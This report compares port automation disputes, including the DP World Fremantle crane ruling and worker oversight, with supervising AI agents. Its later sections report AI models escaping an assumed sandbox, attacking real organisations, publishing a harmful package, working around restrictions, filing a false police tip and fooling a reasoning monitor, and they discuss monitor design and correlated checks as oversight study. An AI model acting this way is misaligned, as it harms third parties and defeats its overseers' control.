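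CICTAR also found that dockworkers' share of the company's Australian revenue had fallen from about half to about a third since 2019, and argued that more automation would have a similar effect. But rising charges for handling containers on the land side drove up that revenue, so the fall in the wage share is weak evidence of what driverless trucks would do.

The union's demand for shorter hours wouldn't save nearly as many jobs as it says are at risk. Dockworkers at the company now work 32 to 35 hours a week, depending on the terminal. If each person works 28 hours, everyone can keep a job as long as the total work falls by no more than:

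1 − 28/32 = 12.5% at a 32-hour terminal

1 − 28/35 = 20% at a 35-hour terminal

DP World employs about 1,800 people in Australia. Losing 1,000 jobs would mean about 56% less work, and sharing the rest equally among the current workers would give each only 14 to 16 hours a week. The demand therefore makes more sense as a way to share the gains from moderate automation than as protection against the union's worst case.

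The union also accuses DP World of hiding its plan until pay talks had ended, so that workers could not lawfully strike over it, according to Green Left's *Maritime union calls out DP World's AI union-busting push*. A tribunal official approved the Fremantle agreement in April 2024, and the company notified the union of its plans that October. This timing is consistent with the accusation but doesn't establish the motive, because companies often settle pay before they make large investments. Either way, the union lost its best chance to bargain over whether to automate. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which supports the union, wants no automation without the workforce's agreement, which DP World's agreements don't require.

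Talks continue terminal by terminal. Only Brisbane has a start date, February 2027, according to Freight News. The campaign was still under way in October 2026, when the Communist Party of Australia's *Maritime Union unites with international unions to fight automation* (2026) reported that the union was working with unions abroad.

### Is a remote desk automation?

The main question in the Fremantle case was how much control a person keeps over a partly automated machine. DP World wants to move the drivers of its four ship cranes from cabs 38 metres up to desks in a nearby building. The union said this was automation and should trigger the nine months of talks and the panel. The judge ruled for the company, though not on every point (Banks-Smith, 2026, *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*).

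DP World first argued that the automation rules applied only to yard equipment. The judge disagreed, so a change at the quay can also trigger the process. The union argued that any significant change should trigger it, whether or not the change involved automation. The judge rejected that too, partly because the clause is titled "Automation" and grew out of a 2015 dispute over automating DP World's Sydney terminal.

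The remaining question was who would control the crane. Sean Pitt, a DP World training manager who had driven ship cranes for 16 years, said the operator would still use joysticks and the crane would stop if the operator let go. Software would help steady the load, slow its landing, measure the gap between two containers and adjust for the ship's tilt, but the operator could override its suggestions. The union's lawyer suggested that the operator's real job would be to oversee these functions and step in when they went wrong. Pitt replied that the functions worked only when the operator was moving the crane.

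Minutes of a safety committee meeting in August 2025 gave the union some support. Two Fremantle drivers had just tried the system at DP World's terminal in Busan, South Korea. When a colleague asked whether they had been in full control throughout, one answered: "No – assisted with final line up." He added that this didn't happen on the current cranes. But he also said that the operator's hands stay on the controls.

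Shane Freeman, a foreman and union delegate, believed that operators would take their hands off the joysticks while the crane positioned itself. The judge preferred Pitt's evidence because Freeman had never used the system and was relying on meetings and what colleagues had told him. In the judge's view, an automated process is one that substantially removes "any active human input, skill or judgement", and this system would not do that.

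That seems a sensible reading of the agreement, but it doesn't address cases that fall between driving and supervising. A driver can have a hand on the joystick and still come to rely on the software for the last few centimetres. Whether that happens at Fremantle will depend on how often the software is right and how often drivers practise without it. The ruling did not have to settle either question.

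The judge found one element of automation, in the foreman's job. A foreman stands on the quay, checks the order of containers against a handheld device, and presses a button to confirm each one as it leaves the crane. Cameras that read container numbers will take over the confirming. Freeman called this a core duty, but the judge considered it a small part of the job and found that losing it would not affect foremen's employment, training or chances of promotion.

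Those are the right questions for a labour agreement, but for oversight it matters more how many wrong containers a foreman catches with that check. The terminal loses nothing if the cameras are more accurate, though if they sometimes read a valid number that is wrong, a person who might have noticed will no longer be checking.

DP World told the court that it planned no redundancies among crane drivers or foremen, and that the second driver in each crew would still guide the first from the ship when the view was blocked. It expected to gain 1.6 moves per crane-hour and to need fewer crews, which would mean less work for casual staff. Its operations director could not promise that the second driver's job would still exist in ten years. He accepted that operators could in theory work from another city or country, but said the company had no plan for this. The union called the project a step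 towards full automation, but the judge would rule only on what the company had proposed.

### Whether a required person makes the terminal safer

No published study seems to compare accident rates at terminals with different staffing rules. Injuries at Auckland rose as the port ran short of stevedores, which suggests that having too few people for the work is dangerous, but doesn't show that one person per crane is safer than one person per six. S&P Global notes that physically separating automated yard cranes from trucks makes heavy equipment less likely to hit a driver or dockworker. A rule requiring more staff could reduce that benefit if it put them back in the yard, but not if they worked at desks.

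A person can prevent an accident only if they have enough information to notice the danger, the authority to act and the time to do so. The table applies these conditions to four of the jobs involved in the disputes.

| Job | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a new US yard crane | Cameras and sensors | Controls moves for ships and trucks | One crane, when ship and gate work coincide |
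| Added maintenance worker, New Jersey | Condition of the equipment | Repairs it but does not operate it | Not set by the one-operator rule |
| Remote ship-crane driver, Fremantle | Screens, and a colleague on the ship | Drives the crane and can override the software | One crane |
| Ship foreman, Fremantle | Direct view of the quay, but no longer confirms each container | Directs the crew | More, without the confirmations |

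The maintenance job in New Jersey counts towards job protection as much as an operator's job would. It may well prevent breakdowns, but it doesn't enable anyone to stop a crane that is lowering a container onto the wrong trailer. A terminal needs that worker more than another operator if worn parts cause more trouble than badly handled exceptions.

The weakness of the US rule on new yard cranes is that its minimum of one operator per crane applies only while ships and trucks are both being served. A large ship can keep every yard crane busy at night when the gate is shut, and the number of operators then depends on local talks. Those talks would go better if both sides knew how many requests for help to expect per hour.

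The new technology rules also give workers limited authority. Operators control their own cranes, but the rules don't provide for anyone in the workforce to suspend a whole group of machines or refuse to restart it. The union has the right to withhold labour over breaches of the rules, but a fault in a crane that the employer introduced properly may not count as a breach.

Some of the contract's less prominent clauses may do more for oversight than the bans. After a machine's initial warranty ends, the US contract requires one union mechanic for each supplier employee who comes to do extended warranty work, and the mechanic must receive the warranty documentation. This gives the terminal's own mechanics a chance to learn how the machine fails before they have to repair it without help, though an employer may see it as paying two people for one job.

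### Do workers see faults first?

Unions argue that the people who work beside the machines notice problems before managers do. OHS Reps' *DP World Plans for Automation Make Australian Ports Less Safe* makes a version of this argument, saying that new technology creates substantial risks where employees have to work with automated processes, and that employers should consult those employees before introducing it.

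The Fremantle minutes are a small example of how this can work. Two drivers tried the new system, their colleagues questioned them about it, and the minutes recorded a difference from the current cranes almost six months before DP World decided to go ahead. A supplier's demonstration might not have revealed that difference. In Auckland, a stevedore's doubts about the testing also turned out to be well founded.

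Freeman had worked on the wharf for 30 years, but his account of the remote desk was second-hand and the judge did not accept it. Experience with old machines helps workers ask good questions about new ones, but they need to use the new machines to answer those questions. The US procedure allows a demonstration during negotiations, usually lasting no more than 30 days. That is long enough to find an awkward control but probably too short to reveal a rare fault.

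Both sides also have reasons to describe the machines selectively. A union that wants more staff benefits from reports of faults, while a company that has already bought the cranes benefits from calling those faults temporary. A jointly chosen auditor, as in the US contract, is a good way to address this. The auditor would be more useful if it had a standing right to see records of stops, collisions and requests for help, instead of being invited to investigate after a complaint.

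A terminal could test the unions' claim by recording who or what first detected each fault: a sensor, a remote operator, a mechanic, a foreman or a truck driver. After a year, negotiators could see which workers catch problems that the software misses. If foremen caught many wrong containers, the union would have a safety case for keeping their check. If they caught almost none, the employer could remove the check with less risk, and the two sides could negotiate over employment rather than safety.

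## What port experience suggests for overseeing AI agents

An AI agent can leave a fuller record of its work than a crane, because a computer can save everything the agent reads, writes and does. In 2026 AI developers published some of what they found in those records, including failures that nobody had noticed at the time. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Like ABB and Kalmar, Anthropic sells what it describes, so its reports of accidents are easier to trust than its reports of how well its safeguards work.

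The table lists the lessons that seem worth proposing. "Both fields" means that evidence from ports and from AI agents supports the lesson, "ports alone" means that the evidence comes only from ports, and "analogy only" means that the lesson rests on a similarity between the two kinds of work.

| Proposed lesson | Support |
|---|---|
| Save people's attention for the few actions that could do lasting harm | Both fields, but only as current practice |
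| Make the software stop and ask when it cannot finish a task | Both fields |
| Enforce limits from outside the software, and test that they work | Both fields |
| Look for silent errors using information the software does not control | Both fields |
| Keep a separate record from which work can resume | Ports alone |
| Let someone outside the project decide when to restart | Ports alone, from one case |
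| Schedule regular work without the software | Analogy only |
| Set a minimum number of people per agent | Analogy only |

### Watching and approving

A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median lasts about 45 seconds.)

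Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. This is plausible, and the change resembles a crane driver's move from driving one machine to supervising several. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they supply missing information or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. Users who keep the tool for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early. Above all, the study did not count the mistakes that users missed, and ports have no such count either.

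Requiring a person to approve every step has a different weakness, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". People stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they review carefully. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 3% at random and caught only 3% of the harmful ones. To find out how carefully users review, a company would have to insert some requests that a careful person would refuse, and count the refusals.

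Careful reading also takes time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 30 times an hour and a proper check takes one minute. One agent keeps its supervisor busy half the time. Two agents take up the whole hour, and requests start to pile up as they did in the exception queue. The supervisor then has to read less carefully, slow the agents down or stop approving each step.

Anthropic has made auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions, the default on most of its plans. It reports that these checks matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to welcome those test results. Some of that 25% difference may exist because heavy users are more likely to choose auto mode.

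A compromise is to ask a person to approve only irreversible actions. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. Tianjin's terminal similarly keeps a person for loading and unloading street trucks.

The hard part is recognising those eight actions. In Anthropic's study, Claude itself classified the actions, and even submitting an ordinary web form can have serious consequences.

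### Asking for help

A yard crane that can't complete a move stops because its designers gave it few other options. An AI agent can usually ask for help, give up or look for another way to reach the goal, and the model that ran into difficulty also chooses which of these to do.

Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

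This doesn't show that agents ask when they should. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Counting questions alone would reward an agent that asked about everything, so a better test would have experienced programmers read a sample of sessions and mark every point where a sensible colleague would have asked. Researchers could then count how many of those points prompted a question from the agent, and how many of its questions came at other points.

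The known failures suggest that agents do more harm by failing to ask a person than by asking unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. It calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The equivalent in a container yard would be a crane that found a lane closed and entered it by another route.

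An agent that tries to stop needs a way to do so. In a January 2026 security test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Every automated yard crane has a state in which unfinished work can wait for a person. An agent needs a similar state, and training that makes a reported failure an acceptable result.

### Boundaries

That January test was one of four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the models got into other organisations' real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked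 a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to touch. The tests therefore relied mainly on a barrier that was missing, though the people running them thought it was in place. Keeping a barrier separate from the software it contains, as Auckland did with its geofence, doesn't help if the barrier is open. The better port scanners test themselves for faults, and an AI developer could do the same by having a small program inside the test environment try to reach an outside address before each run. If the program reached it, the run would not start.

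The mistaken belief about the barrier also narrowed the search for damage. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan left out a set of tests that had also been online, so the company did not find the January incident until August.

Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents. But many agents need the internet to do their work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35%. The test ran without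 the security safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

An agent on the open internet has no equivalent of a fence, so its supervisors have to rely more on rules about behaviour. Auckland's port relied on such a rule around its ship cranes, where Kalati died. Rules for agents also have gaps, and one gap led to the false police tip.

### Failures that raise no alarm

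On 18 July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false statement that it might have seen someone near the scene. The model was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

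The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until the company told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

A crash in a yard leaves a dent, and a misplaced container eventually turns up. But nothing forced anyone to notice the tip, even though the evidence was in the log from the first night.

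AI agents' logs can be too large for people to read. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. Spending one minute on each flagged record would take a person about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

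The reviewing software can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, and the checks in auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

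Port engineers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem by adding a second, independent measurement, such as the laser that detects a truck still locked to its container. A record kept at the edge of the network could provide a similar check on an agent, because it would show the traffic that actually left, regardless of what the agent wrote.

Even the successful monitors had an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what had happened. The evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure is much weaker.

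### Stopping and starting again

Software can stop an AI agent before a person notices a problem, much as a scanner stops a straddle carrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks a dangerous action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When an agent can act within seconds, software has to step in first because a person would be too slow.

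However, speed was not the main problem in the four incidents. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who checked every two hours would have had at least four chances to end it, provided they recognised what they were seeing.

Managers decided on the larger stops. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its logs on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. Two days earlier OpenAI, another AI developer, had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find its own incidents. Ports lose this benefit when they keep their near misses private. In October Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm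 that its monitoring worked.

Stopping a crane stops the harm, but the harm from an AI agent can continue after the agent is stopped. If the agent has published a harmful package, the systems that installed it remain compromised. Stopping the agent also doesn't delete any copies it has made of data. Deleted records may be recoverable, but only if somebody kept a copy that the agent couldn't alter. The outages at Nagoya and Transnet showed how much a restart depends on accurate records, so it seems sensible to keep protected copies of the records that agents can change.

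Anthropic will itself judge when its monitoring is good enough to reconnect the tests. Auckland's port also made this kind of decision itself after its first crash, and it had a second crash seven months later. One case can't show that an outside decision would have prevented the second crash. However, Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR can criticise a decision to reconnect the tests, but nothing in the published terms suggests that it can block one.

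Outside investigators are also useful because early explanations can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

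### Whether supervisors keep their skill

If Bainbridge is right, supervisors will get less practice as agents improve. This may already be happening to Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The remaining interventions may also be harder if the agent now handles the easy problems itself.

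The best experiment so far involved people who were still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers use an unfamiliar code library, with or without an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group was not significantly faster on average, although people who handed the whole task to the assistant saved some time.

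It is discouraging that the largest gap appeared in finding errors, because that is much of what a supervisor of programming agents does. The participants were new to the library, though, so the experiment measured learning rather than skill decay. It bears on Bainbridge's worry about a generation that has never run the plant by hand, but it doesn't show what experienced programmers lose. The participants also used an assistant that answered questions and wrote code on request. An agent that does the whole job might leave them with even less practice, or give them more time to study the result.

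Experienced programmers spend enough time with agents that it could affect their skills. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Those hours could give them a lot of practice in reading code, or hardly any if they approve changes without reading them. If programmers respond as the Polish endoscopists did, a change could appear within months, though the endoscopists' task was visual.

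Regular work without the agent is therefore a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown that it is effective. A software company could test this more easily than a port could. The company could randomly choose which programmers work without an agent one day a month, plant the same errors in everyone's code, and compare how many each group finds.

### What rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out what human oversight of a "high-risk" system has to make possible. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as recruitment or deciding who gets credit, so most programming agents probably fall outside the rule. Where the article applies, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

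- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state"

The duties vary with the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. For most uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

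The list gives supervisors more powers than the EU's new machinery rules do, and it mentions over-reliance, which port rules seldom do. The safe halt is the hardest item to apply to an agent. Stopping halfway through a transfer between two databases could leave both wrong, so the designer has to decide in advance what the agent must finish, what it must undo and what it can leave unfinished.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The date for a particular system depends on its category and the final form of the delay.

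Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, covers the model's behaviour but not the supervisor's powers. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

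The instruction to fail rather than work around the rules targets what Anthropic calls persistence. It would also make an agent more like a yard crane. But writing this rule is easier than training a model to follow it in every situation. An emergency stop on a crane works whatever the control software is doing, and an agent needs an equivalent, such as a separate system that can cut off its network access and passwords.

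Some unions have won rules that set the number of people per machine. A similar rule for agents would be easy to write, but probably also easy to meet without good oversight, since a person who approves 97% of requests without reading them would count towards the minimum as much as one who reads every line. Even in ports, no published study seems to show that fixed ratios reduce accidents. For agents, it would make more sense to specify what the person must be able to see and stop, and how much time they need for each decision.

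### Where the comparison fails

Many port safeguards depend on knowing the right answer in advance. A container has a number, a weight and an assigned slot, and a terminal can set a limit on how far out of position a crane may be. There is no similar limit to set for an agent asked to improve a program or research a company. Software can check that the program runs and that the agent stayed within its permitted systems, but it can't confirm by a simple measurement that the research is true. Port experience is therefore more useful for keeping an agent within limits than for judging the quality of its work.

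What an agent is told about its audience can also change its behaviour. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A crane's position sensor gives the same reading whoever looks at it. Testers have to consider whether the test itself changed the agent's behaviour, so a good test record is less reassuring for an agent than for a crane.

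Software, however, offers ways to investigate that no port has. Auckland's port could not repeat its first crash a hundred times, but Anthropic could restart its models from saved points in an incident, change the evidence in front of them and see what they did next. One research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the systems were real, but when the company re-ran the episode, the model usually carried on.

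Replays also let a company compare one model with the next. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. They might behave better in a real environment, or the statement might again be an excuse.

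A company can use a second model to check the first, and a third to check the second, for much less than hiring people would cost. These checks are weaker when the models are copies, because copies can share the same faults. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same test.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of harmful actions. If p is that share and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same action is:

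p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, so the second checker adds nothing. A bad update that stops 25 cranes at once is also a correlated failure, but stopped cranes are easy to see.

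Several different kinds of check are therefore more useful than many copies of the same one. A network log, a model that reads the agent's actions without its explanations, and a person who approves the few irreversible steps are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The person may well be the least accurate of the three on routine actions, but can notice that the task itself is a bad idea. For example, somebody might have noticed this before sending an agent to practise on random websites.
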